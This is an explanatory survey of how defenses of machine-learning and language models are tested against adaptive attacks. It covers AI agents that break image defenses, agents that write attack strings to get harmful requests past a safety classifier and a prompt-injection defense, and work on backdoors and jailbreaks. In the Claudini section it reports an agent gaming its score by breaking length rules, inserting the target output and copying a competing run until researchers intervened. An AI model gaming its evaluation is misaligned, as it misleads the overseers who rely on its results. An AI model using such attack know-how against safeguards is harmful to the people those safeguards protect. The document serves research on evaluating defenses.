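AutoAdvExBench measures whether a language-model agent can do what the researchers who ran the re-tests did. Two of those researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, helped build it. The agent may receive the paper that describes a defense, its code, a working version of the defended classifier, a budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered images that stay within the budget and fool the classifier. The rules don't limit its computing time or number of attempts.

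Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defenses from a Google self-study course. The course's creators had rewritten published defenses to be as short and clear as possible.

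General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through four steps based on the advice in the 2019 guide. The table gives the number of real implementations on which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each step.

| Step | Completed, of 51 | Why the agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image in a standard format | 31 | The defense altered images with complicated code that the agent couldn't convert |
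| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 | Some part had no simple differentiable version |
| Take one gradient step that fools the classifier | 13 | The gradient existed but pointed nowhere useful |
| Repeat the step many times | 11 | Following the gradient didn't lead to an adversarial example |

Carlini and colleagues count a defense as broken when an attack pushes its accuracy below half its value on unaltered images. This is a modest standard, since the re-tests often reached 0%. An agent might still never score 100% under this standard, because some defenses work. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network would narrowly count as unbroken, with 87% accuracy on unaltered images and 44% under AutoAttack.

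Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defenses, but only 6 of the 51 real implementations according to the paper's text, or 9 according to one of its captions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real implementations (11) but fewer of the course defenses (13). In the conference version published later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course defenses and 30% of the real ones. Several agents together broke 87% and 37%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so current ones would probably break more.

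### What stopped the agent on real code

Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came at the first step, before the attack began. Old code was a large part of the problem. In the first version of the study, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the early TensorFlow didn't have.

Giving the agent the paper describing the defense didn't improve its results and sometimes worsened them, because the agent usually got stuck before the description became useful. Giving it a published attack on the same defense didn't significantly raise its success rate either.

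Other failures were closer to the errors people had made. In one case, the agent replaced an operation that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixels. This met the requirement for a gradient but gave the attack no direction to follow. When a defense had obfuscated gradients that got past the third step, the agent never found a correct way around them, although Athalye and colleagues had published general techniques for this in 2018.

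These obstacles matter less to designers testing a new defense, because they already have code that runs, know which part has no derivative and can explain the rest to the agent. The success rate on the course defenses may therefore be a better guide to what designers could achieve than the rate on other people's old code. But the course defenses are simplified versions of well-known ones, and the models' training data may include attacks on them. Price is not an obstacle, since running the agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

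### Agents that write attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) describes a different use of coding agents. They look for better general attack algorithms against language models, and people choose the target. The attacks add a short string of tokens $s$ to a model's input to make it produce a chosen output $t_1,\dots,t_T$. Every algorithm in the study tries to minimize the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\left(t_i \mid c(s), t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\right)$$

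Here $c(s)$ is the full input including the added string, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token of the chosen output. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce that output. The attacker has the model's weights and can use its gradients.

The agent, which was Claude Opus 4.6 in most runs, started with the code and results of 33 existing algorithms. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and used the score to plan the next one. The researchers then tested the algorithms on cases the agent had not seen.

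One target was an OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The best existing algorithm got 48% of 40 harmful requests past it, and the best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent got 75% and 80% through. The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve language-model defenses re-tested in 2025. The best existing algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after a standard tuning program adjusted its settings, and the best agent-written algorithms succeeded every time.

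Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing algorithms and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas mainly concerned how to restart a search that had got stuck. The library of earlier work was essential. On a test in which the algorithms had to force random outputs, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with all 33 algorithms. When it started with only one, it reached 2.12, even though it could search the internet. The study reports no fundamentally new method, but suggests that its setup may have held the agent back by letting it learn only from complete attack runs.

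People also had to supervise the search. Late in one run, the agent began to lower its score by using longer strings than the rules allowed and by trying many random starting points. This didn't help on unseen cases. Another agent put the required output into the starting string, and the researchers told it to stop. They intervened again when it copied from a competing run on the same computers.

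### Automated search as a minimum

*Claudini* proposes that any new defense should at least withstand attacks found by this kind of search. This is a reasonable minimum, because a defense that fails is not robust, whether a person or an AI wrote the attack. The agent also found stronger attacks than a conventional program did by tuning published algorithms.

But the search automates less of an adaptive attack than the proposal suggests. The agent developed the algorithms used on MetaSecAlign by forcing random outputs from three unrelated models. The algorithms then used MetaSecAlign's weights to compute each string, but they were not designed for that defense. By the definition used for image defenses, this was a strong static method used by an attacker who had the weights. The agent did work directly on the OpenAI classifier, but the researchers had already decided which output to force,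 including the part that skips the model's reasoning. If the loss had been wrong for the defense, as in several of the 2020 cases, the search would still have optimized it.

A minimum of this kind would also be hard to specify. In the random-output test, one of the four agents did worse than the best existing algorithm with tuned settings, so a designer could pass by picking a weak agent. A test introduced as a minimum can also become the only test researchers run, which is roughly what happened to AutoAttack.

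Something similar may be happening with AutoDojo, an automated prompt-injection benchmark that Ma and colleagues published in June 2026. Within a few months, at least three other papers had used it to test their defenses. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds. *APEX* (2026) ran AutoDojo and two other public attacks, optimizing each one separately against every defense it compared. *CoDeL* (2026) reports that AutoDojo succeeded 8% of the time against its own defense and 19% against MetaSecAlign.

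This is better than replaying fixed texts, and it supports the idea that designers will run adaptive attacks if someone makes them easy to run. However, AutoDojo's attacker doesn't know which defense it faces, and it gets only six rounds, compared with the 800 queries allowed in the 2025 re-tests. The 8% for CoDeL is a lower bound on what an attacker who had read the paper could achieve. CoDeL's designers had also trained it on AgentDojo, the benchmark AutoDojo is built on.

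### Tuning, inventing and understanding

The 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated covers three kinds of work. One is tuning an attack, which programs can now do well. AutoAttack tuned step sizes in 2020, and the agents in *Claudini* tuned many settings at once. Another is inventing attacks, which agents can do to a limited extent, mostly by recombining what people have published.

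Understanding a new defense means finding the part that matters and choosing a loss whose optimum is a successful attack. This was the decisive work in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues had to work out, for example, that an image with ordinary-looking logits would get past the Odds detector. *Claudini* doesn't test this ability because the researchers supplied the loss.

AutoAdvExBench tests this claim, but imperfectly. If an agent breaks a real defense without a person designing the attack, it is too strong to say that a program cannot design one. But Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free search alone can break many defenses, so some of the successes may have required no understanding. Running AutoAttack on the same 51 implementations would show how many. A harder test would use defenses published after the model's training ended and compare the agent's result with an expert's.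 Until an agent does well on such a test, a designer can leave the tuning to a program but still needs someone to check that the attack targets the right thing.

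## Whether real attackers know the defense

Testing a defense against an informed attacker takes a lot of work, and many people who run deployed systems doubt that they face such attackers. Outsiders usually have neither the model's weights nor a description of its protections, and they often have easier ways to attack the system. This objection assumes both that real attackers don't use methods from the research literature, such as following gradients, and that they don't know how the defense works. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but there is much less for the second.

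### What researchers found when they looked for real attacks

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for the objection. The team included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples or gradients.

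They then asked a security company for data from a deployed detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the team found tricks that phishers have used for decades. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks, describes what seems to be the same case and lists blurred, cropped and stretched company logos.

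The team also studied a 2021 contest in which competitors had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so the attack with the fewest queries was also the slowest. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers who measure an attack only by its number of queries overlook the attacker's time. They reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

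Some deployed systems also give attackers little information. Facebook's spam detector combines machine learning with other methods in four layers. The upper layers block attacks that need many attempts. The system responds after a delay, and its response reflects several layers, so a spammer may not know that a model was involved.

These findings show that simple attacks often suffice, but they are weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks don't happen. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have excluded any page that an attacker had optimized until the detector accepted it with high confidence. The incident database has a similar gap. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), it depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, who are unlikely to notice a malicious file that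 got past a filter. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious in the text than in their title, writing that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

Their search is also several years old. The database held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024 and 1,366 by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Newer papers repeat the conclusion, but they rely partly on the same study. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it when arguing that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see or query the model. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) also cite it, along with one later study, and report that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and tampering with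 suppliers' software to attacks optimized against a model. They still recommend preparing for optimized attacks because the damage could be large, especially when the target is an autonomous agent.

Attackers have targeted language models more openly. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites one study that collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts in circulation and another that found 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets. These services either jailbroke public models or ran models without safety training.

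Attackers who never compute a gradient may still know a lot about the defense. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a security company's finding, describes emails in which attackers hid harmless text to get past filters. The method requires no access to a model, but it works because harmless words make a filter less likely to flag a message. Researchers got past spam filters in a similar way in 2004.

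### Choosing rules that match a threat

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised a broader version of the objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that most papers on defenses against small changes to inputs studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any particular security problem. They wrote that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real situation that fits those rules.

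"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sets out rules that specify what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, which inputs the attacker may submit and who moves first. The permitted inputs range from changes that nobody could notice to anything at all. In one example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match must get it past software that recognizes copyrighted video. Viewers don't mind odd cropping or a large border, so the changes can be obvious as long as the match remains watchable. Assuming a limit of 8/255 per pixel would greatly understate what this attacker can do.

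The streamer probably knows less about the model than a white-box attacker does but can change the input much more, so Gilmer and colleagues don't argue that the standard attacker is too strong in every respect.

The order of moves affects what an attacker can know about a defense. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a detector on them. Several of the detectors re-tested in 2017 worked only in that case. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have prevented the cycle of researchers proposing such detectors and others breaking them. Assuming that the attacker moves first would be unrealistic for most deployed filters, because spammers and malware writers can change their methods when the old ones stop working.

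Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) take the objection furthest in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, arguing that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models. They rate white-box evasion as impractical, with a probability near zero. An attacker with white-box access could usually do the damage more easily another way, for example by editing a medical record instead of altering a scan to mislead the model that reads it.

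Their argument about cost starts from a simple formula. Let $A$ be an ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then do equally well when

$$z = pA$$

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, robustness is worth having only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the cost of training.

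Real defenses do worse than the formula assumes. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network had 95% accuracy on clean images, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 87% on clean images and 44% under AutoAttack. At those rates, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. But if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls below 2%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan out of reach of the courts.

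This argument is about whether to buy robustness, and a company still needs a strong test to make the comparison, because it has to know how the robust model performs under attack. If it relies on a figure that is too high because the attack was weak, it will pay for protection it doesn't get.

### How attackers make up for what they don't know

Raff and colleagues define a white-box attacker as someone who has the training data and knows the model and its defenses. They class an attacker who has read about the defense but lacks the weights as grey-box, and they rate grey-box evasion as realistic and more likely than black-box evasion. Their objection therefore applies mainly to knowledge of the weights and data, and it leaves open whether attackers know the design.

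Designs often become known. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organization MITRE, and found that robust models helped most after a theft or leak of data and when customers have the product on their own computers and can take it apart. In one leak they reviewed, a badly configured web service let anyone obtain a facial recognition company's code and training data. The antivirus product Cylance, which outsiders could take apart, combined a machine-learning detector with a list of trusted content to prevent false alarms. Attackers could extract the list and paste pieces of it into malicious files, which the detector then accepted. This attack needed no gradients, but it depended entirely on knowing the defense, and it exploited an addition to the model.

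When a company adopts a published defense, attackers can read how it works. They may not know which defense the company chose, but by Shannon's 1949 argument, having to choose among ten published designs adds little to the work of breaking them.

Attackers can also make up for missing knowledge with substitute models and queries. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) says that training a similar model and attacking that one makes the distinction between full knowledge and none "far less relevant". In their study of Gmail's file-type detector, Nasr and colleagues use gradients to choose changes, but they assume that a real attacker could follow the same procedure by trying random changes and keeping the best. *From Models to Services* reports that simple attacks combining prompt templates with random search succeed almost every time on many language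 models.

Substitutes don't always work as well outside the laboratory. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. Queries help only if the system answers them. Against the language-model defense MELON, an uninformed attacker who could test every attempt did nearly as well as one who knew the design. An attacker who gets no clear response from a spam filter or network monitor can't learn this way, so knowing the design beforehand should help them more.

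Whether real attackers know the defense does not matter when a test is meant to show how a model behaves in the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues criticize only papers that claim a security purpose. Raff and colleagues accept that laboratory threat models are useful for understanding what models can and cannot do.

### Who looks for flaws in a closed system

Hiding a design also affects people who search for flaws to report. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to study who is likely to find a flaw first in open and closed systems. Park and Park describe their model as the first rigorous one of this question.

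In the simplest version there are two searchers and two systems, which are identical except that one is open and one is closed. Each searcher is malicious with probability $\beta$ and otherwise well-meaning, and doesn't know which kind the other is. Each may examine one system. The open one costs nothing to examine and the closed one costs $k$. This cost can include missing documentation or the risk of a lawsuit. A searcher who examines a system alone is certain to find a flaw first. If both examine the same system, searcher 1 finds the flaw first with probability

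$$p_1 = \frac{w(s_1)}{w(s_1)+w(s_2)}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their skills and the weight $w$ rises with skill. A malicious searcher who wins gets a reward $V_B$ by exploiting or selling the flaw. A well-meaning one reports it and gets a smaller reward $V_G$, such as a bounty, a better reputation or the satisfaction of having helped.

In a worked example, two searchers have equal skill, so each wins half the time when they compete. One searcher in five is malicious. The reward is 10 for a malicious searcher and 3 for a well-meaning one, and the closed system has a cost of 2. Each searcher expects a well-meaning rival to choose the open system and a malicious rival to choose the closed one. The chance of meeting the rival at the open system is therefore 0.8, so the chance of winning there is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. At the closed system, the chance of meeting the rival is 0.2, and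 the chance of winning is 0.9.

| Searcher | Expected gain from the open system | Expected gain from the closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 |
| Malicious | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7 |

The well-meaning searcher does better at the open system and the malicious one at the closed system. This is an equilibrium, because each behaves as the other expects and neither gains by changing. Both kinds of searcher would like to avoid competition, but only the malicious one stands to gain enough to make that worthwhile. The chance that anyone examines the closed system is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, and whoever finds its flaw is malicious. For the open system the chance is 96%, and whoever finds the flaw reports it.

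The separation is this clean only because of the numbers. Park and Park prove that, with two searchers and a malicious reward at least twice the cost, a flaw found in the closed system is more likely to have a malicious finder than a flaw found in the open one. But the result applies only to systems in which somebody finds a flaw, and secrecy can still work by discouraging nearly everyone from searching. If the closed system cost 4.8 to examine, a malicious searcher would be willing to try it only about one time in ten, assuming both searchers follow the same strategy. A malicious searcher would then find the closed system's flaw first only 4% of the time, compared with 18% for the open system.

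With many searchers this advantage disappears, because someone will almost certainly examine each system. Park and Park prove that, with enough searchers, malicious searchers are more likely to win a closed system than an open one even without the condition. They give deliberately cautious estimates of how many searchers are enough when one in five is malicious. The estimates are below 100 for 48 of the 54 combinations of settings they tried. The highest is 4,303, when the two groups value a find almost equally and skill matters a great deal.

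The result assumes that malicious searchers tend to gain more than well-meaning ones, that both groups have the same range of skill, and that at least some well-meaning searchers can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone faced even a small cost, the proof for large numbers might fail, although Park and Park expect the conclusion to hold for realistic numbers.

Some of these assumptions fit machine learning well. Apruzzese and colleagues found that deployed systems are rarely open to researchers, which makes searching them for flaws hard. Well-meaning researchers also often have little reason to search, since they get little credit for breaking a single defense. The assumptions fit a hosted chatbot less well. Its operator may hide everything about it, but anyone with an account can attack it with little effort, so secrecy keeps out fewer attackers and fewer well-meaning researchers.

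### When the flaw cannot be patched

In the model, a system is safer when a well-meaning person finds its flaw first, because that person will report it and someone will fix it. Park and Park do not model what happens after the discovery. They do argue that the growing backlog of software flaws, which AI tools find faster than people can repair, would strengthen their result, because well-meaning searchers would lose motivation if their reports led nowhere. This is plausible as a prediction about who searches, but a report that leads nowhere also does less to protect the system.

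In the worked example, let $r$ be the chance that a reported flaw gets fixed, and assume the worst case, in which attackers learn of every reported flaw that remains. The open system is then exposed with probability $0.96(1-r)$ and the closed one with probability 0.36, so the open system is safer only if $r$ is above 62.5%.

Neural networks are harder to fix than ordinary software, where a patch usually removes the flaw. A developer can train the network on the reported adversarial examples, but adversarial training has given only partial protection. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining every few months so that old attacks stop working. That may help, but adversarial examples can transfer to the retrained model, as they did between separately trained detectors in 2017.

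Reporting a weakness can still be useful when no repair exists. After Nasr and colleagues found the weakness in Gmail's file-type model, Google deployed the keyed version, which made the attack harder without removing the weakness from the public model. An operator can also put a filter in front of a model, limit what an agent may do, or stop relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. The operator of a hosted model can make these changes for all users at once, whereas a developer who has released a model's weights can't recall the copies.

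Park and Park's result therefore carries over in part. Secrecy should discourage well-meaning searchers from examining a closed model, for the same reasons it does with software. Whether openness makes the model safer depends on what its operator can do with the reports and whether researchers can report flaws privately before attackers learn of them. The calculation's worst-case assumption ignores private reporting, so the 62.5% figure is probably too demanding.

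### Secrecy as an extra layer

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defense that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable because such attackers are more common. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) similarly describes real attackers as having partial knowledge. An operator can make attacks slower and more expensive by keeping a filter's design private.

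It is a mistake to present a result against attackers who don't know the defense as evidence of general robustness. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attacks by people who don't know how it works and 10% of attacks by people who do. The higher figure estimates how well the filter will perform while its design stays secret, and the lower one how well it will perform after a leak. An operator who has only the higher figure can't tell how much protection a leak would remove. The operator would also have trouble restoring that protection, because a design is much harder to replace than a secret key.

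Whether attackers know the defense also matters when AI developers invite outsiders to attack their safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The jailbreaks came from published research, government AI safety institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States, and Anthropic's bug bounty program, which accepts jailbreaks from outside testers. The paper's description of how the jailbreaks were selected includes these sources but not what the testers knew about the safeguards.

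When testers fail to jailbreak a model, readers need to know whether the testers had a description of the safeguards, whether they could see a filter's score or only a refusal, and how long they had. Omitting these details does little harm when a jailbreak works, because the safeguard has failed regardless of what the testers knew.

A developer can give testers this information without publishing it. In Park and Park's terms, a confidential briefing lowers the cost of examining a closed system only for well-meaning searchers. In the worked example, a well-meaning searcher would switch to the closed system if a briefing cut that cost from 2 to below 0.9, or if a bounty raised the reward from 3 to above about 6.7.

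## How often informed attackers were tested, and why the tests fell short

A designer who claims that a defense holds against informed attackers has to test it against one, whatever real attackers know. The best-known figures on how many designers do so come from Tramèr and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and to nearly all by the time of writing. They cite the two earlier re-tests for the first two figures, so those shares are based on a small number of defenses.

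The shares also depend on what counts as adaptive. The right-hand column below counts every paper whose authors changed an attack in any way to suit their own defense, however weak the result.

| Defenses | Share according to Tramèr and colleagues | Authors adapted an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Image detectors re-tested in 2017 | Close to zero | 3 of 7 papers |
| ICLR defenses re-tested in 2018 | One third | 3 or 4 of 9 |
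| Defenses re-tested in 2020 | Nearly all | 7 of 13 |

In the 2018 count, it is unclear whether random resizing was tested against an informed attacker, because its designers attacked 21 of the 12,528 possible patterns. The count leaves out the two papers on adversarial training, because that method produces an ordinary network with no added defense for an attacker to adapt to.

By this count, the share rose only from 43% to 54%, and counting one paper differently would change any of the figures by 8 to 14 percentage points. Three small sets are not enough to show how fast practice changed, though designers may well have become more careful in those years.

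### What the backdoor audit counted

The largest count concerns a different kind of attack, the backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training. For example, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and relabels them, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains the pattern. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses published from 2018 to 2025, all but two of them from nine leading conferences. About 58% of the defenses "consider an adaptive attacker", with 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

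The list of papers by conference includes 133 from AI conferences and 48 from security conferences, so the two percentages represent roughly 73 and 32 papers. The difference would disappear if six fewer security papers had considered an adaptive attacker. Three-quarters of the papers date from 2023 or later, so the 58% mostly reflects recent practice.

In their introduction, however, Abad and colleagues write that researchers "almost never" test defenses against adaptive attackers who know the defense mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with the 58%. For each paper, they recorded whether "an adaptive attacker was tested" and, separately, what the authors assumed the attacker knew about the defense. The 58% therefore probably includes papers that report an experiment and excludes those that only discuss the possibility. "Almost never" may refer to a smaller group of experiments in which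 the attacker knew the defense, but Abad and colleagues give no figure for that group.

Abad and colleagues also use "adaptive" loosely. In one place they list adaptive attacks among the "advanced, stealthy triggers", as if the word described a kind of hidden pattern. They say they re-tested selected defenses against "adaptive, stealthy attacks", but they used five published attacks and did not redesign them for each defense. These are static attacks by the definition used for image defenses. If they applied the same broad meaning when they read the 183 papers, fewer than 58% of the defenses were tested by an attacker who knew the design. They also caution that considering an adaptive attacker is not enough to show that a defense works.

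### Malware detectors and language-model agents

No comparable percentage has been found for malware detection. *Deep Learning for Android Malware Defenses* (2021), a literature review, sorts 16 papers on attacks and protections by how much access the attacker has to the detector. Five consider only white-box attackers, five only black-box attackers, and six both. White-box attackers thus appear in 11 papers, but that is not a count of defenses tested against informed attackers. Some of the papers propose attacks rather than defenses, and an attacker with access to a detector may not have designed the attack to defeat its protections.

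*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) records, for each defense, whether the attacker knows the training data, the defense technique, the features, the learning algorithm and the detector's responses. These entries don't show how well anyone used that knowledge.

For language-model agents, Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers 116 papers, 18 of which propose defenses. Chu coded the papers by the part of the agent they concern and by how long an attack takes to unfold, so the survey doesn't show how designers tested their defenses. Two other reviews, *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), cite a re-test in which Zhan and colleagues broke eight agent defenses. Results for those eight cannot show what share of designers had tried an adaptive attack.

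Researchers who work on these defenses think weak tests are common. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, states that many academic evaluations rely on non-adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues call adaptive testing for language models "strictly worse" than it was for adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. They cite as examples eight works that reuse fixed lists of prompts and three that run optimization attacks, typically without adapting them. If the share of adaptive tests was close to zero in 2017, it could not have fallen much since, so their complaint makes more sense as a judgment about the quality of the tests.

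The figures rise from near zero to nearly all by 2020 and then fall to 58%, but the fall may not reflect a real decline, because the studies chose their samples differently. Carlini and Wagner took every detector in the first seven papers on the subject. The 2018 team took papers from one conference that it read as claiming white-box robustness, and the 2020 team chose defenses for variety. The backdoor audit covers eight years and nine conferences, and it uses its own definition of "adaptive".

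Nearly 60% of the backdoor defenses inspect or repair a model after training, so an informed attacker must plant a backdoor that will survive the defense. Each attempt usually requires training a new model, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can keep adjusting the same image.

### Attacks on the model alone

Many designers described a well-informed attacker and then ran a weaker attack. These figures don't show why, but some designers may have taken "white-box" to mean that the attacker knows only the model, and so left the defense out of the attack.

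The ambiguity in Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide remains. In 2025, Abad and colleagues defined white-box access as access to the model's architecture, weights, training procedure and data, without mentioning the defense. Nasr and colleagues also define it as complete knowledge of the target model, and they decide separately what each attacker learns about the defense.

Guo and colleagues' work on image transformations fits this explanation, since they once used "white-box" for an attacker who did not have the transformation. The Fourier defense's designers also left that defense out of their attack.

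Confusion over the word doesn't explain PixelDefend's test. Its designers also attacked only the network, but they had considered an attack on the whole system and doubted that it would work. The confusion also doesn't explain the k-Winners-Take-All test, because that defense is part of the network and any attack on the network includes it. Such confusion can account only for tests that omitted part of the defense, and even then the authors may have chosen the easier experiment.

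### Searches that failed unnoticed

An attack on the whole defense can still fail because the search for an adversarial input makes no progress. If the tester does not notice, the defense looks robust. This was the main problem in 2018, when seven of the nine defenses turned out to have obfuscated gradients.

The 2020 re-test of *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy* shows that a detail as small as the choice of loss function can undermine a test. In this defense, a network $g$ turns an image into a list of features, and the classifier picks the class whose fixed center $\mu_i$ is closest to them. The designers' attack treated the negative distances as logits and used the standard cross-entropy loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap that large, the softmax function gives every other class a probability of about $10^{-87}$.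 Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient vanishes.

Dividing all the logits by a large constant leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, but it reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Part of the apparent robustness had therefore come from the scale of the numbers. The team then dropped the cross-entropy loss and, for each wrong class $t$, searched for a permitted image $x'$ that solved

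$$\text{minimize}\quad \|g(x')-\mu_t\|_2^2$$

This moves the features directly toward the wrong center, and it left under 0.5% accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues often found hints in designers' own results that the attacks had not converged. In the ensemble-diversity paper, the defended networks scored 30.4% at a budget of 0.02, above the 27.8% of a state-of-the-art adversarially trained network. An attack without a random start also tended to beat the same attack with one, although random starts usually help. In the k-Winners-Take-All paper, two attacks designed for a different measure of distance did almost as well as attacks designed for the one in use.

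However, an attack can fail even when its search works. Roth and colleagues' standard attack on the Odds detector probably converged, but it optimized the wrong objective, so more steps would not have helped.

### Attacks borrowed from other defenses

Roth and colleagues borrowed their adaptive attack from the re-test of the dropout detector without changing the attack's goal, so it had the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues found that such borrowing was common.

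The word "adaptive" has a second meaning that makes such borrowing easier to miss. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) separates attacks that use knowledge of how a defense works from attacks that tune their settings well. Suppose a defense blocks users who submit many similar images. An attacker who knows this can rotate or shift each image so that the defense no longer recognizes it as similar, which is the first kind of adaptation. Tuning the attack's step size is the second kind.

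Research on language models often calls an attack "adaptive" if it uses feedback to improve. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* defines adaptive attacks as black-box procedures that observe the outcome and revise the injection. *PromptArmor* (2025) proposes a guardrail for agents and tests it with AgentVigil, an existing program that generates attack templates and improves them using feedback. AgentVigil was run once on unprotected agents and once on agents with the guardrail. The five best templates from each run were kept, and the second set was called adaptive. Both sets had low success rates.

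That is a better test than replaying a fixed list, because the program could learn from the guardrail's successes and failures. But its creators had not designed it for this guardrail, and without a re-test, nobody can tell whether the five templates mainly reflect the program's limits or the quality of the defense.

Borrowing attack ideas is not a problem in itself, since Nasr and colleagues stress that they broke twelve defenses by carefully applying existing ones. Writing a new attack also doesn't guarantee a good one, as the overcomplicated attack in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* showed.

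### Stopping when the attack fails

Designers can also stop testing too early. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that someone who has worked hard on a defense will easily believe in it, especially once standard attacks have failed. They advised authors to switch at that point to trying as hard as possible to break their own defense.

This is difficult to verify, because papers report attacks but seldom explain why testing stopped. The clearest candidate is random resizing. Xie and colleagues stopped at 21 patterns, even though going from one to 21 had already cut accuracy sharply, but they thought covering every pattern would take too much computation.

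*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* shows how stopping a test early can mislead. In its 500-round tests of whether models could keep secrets, the strongest defenses that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds, then failed almost completely. A designer who stopped testing after 200 rounds would have concluded in good faith that these defenses worked.

A related problem arises when designers change a defense after testing it. Athalye and colleagues point out that the next adaptive attack must then account for the new version. They compare the final adaptive attack to test data, which a researcher holds back until a model is finished. Designers who keep adjusting a defense until the same attack fails have in effect fitted the defense to that attack.

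Careful designers who publish only the defenses that survive their own tests will still publish many weak ones. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas for defenses, 10 of them sound, and their tests expose 80% of the unsound ones. The 10 sound defenses survive along with 18 unsound ones, so 64% of the published defenses do not work. If the tests exposed 90%, nine unsound defenses would survive and still make up 47% of those published. These numbers are invented, but they show why a later team can break most of the defenses in a set even if none of the designers were careless.

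People who attack defenses are tempted to stop looking once an attack succeeds. The 2018 team missed that it had attacked a faulty copy of activation pruning because, after the attack succeeded, it had no obvious reason to look further.

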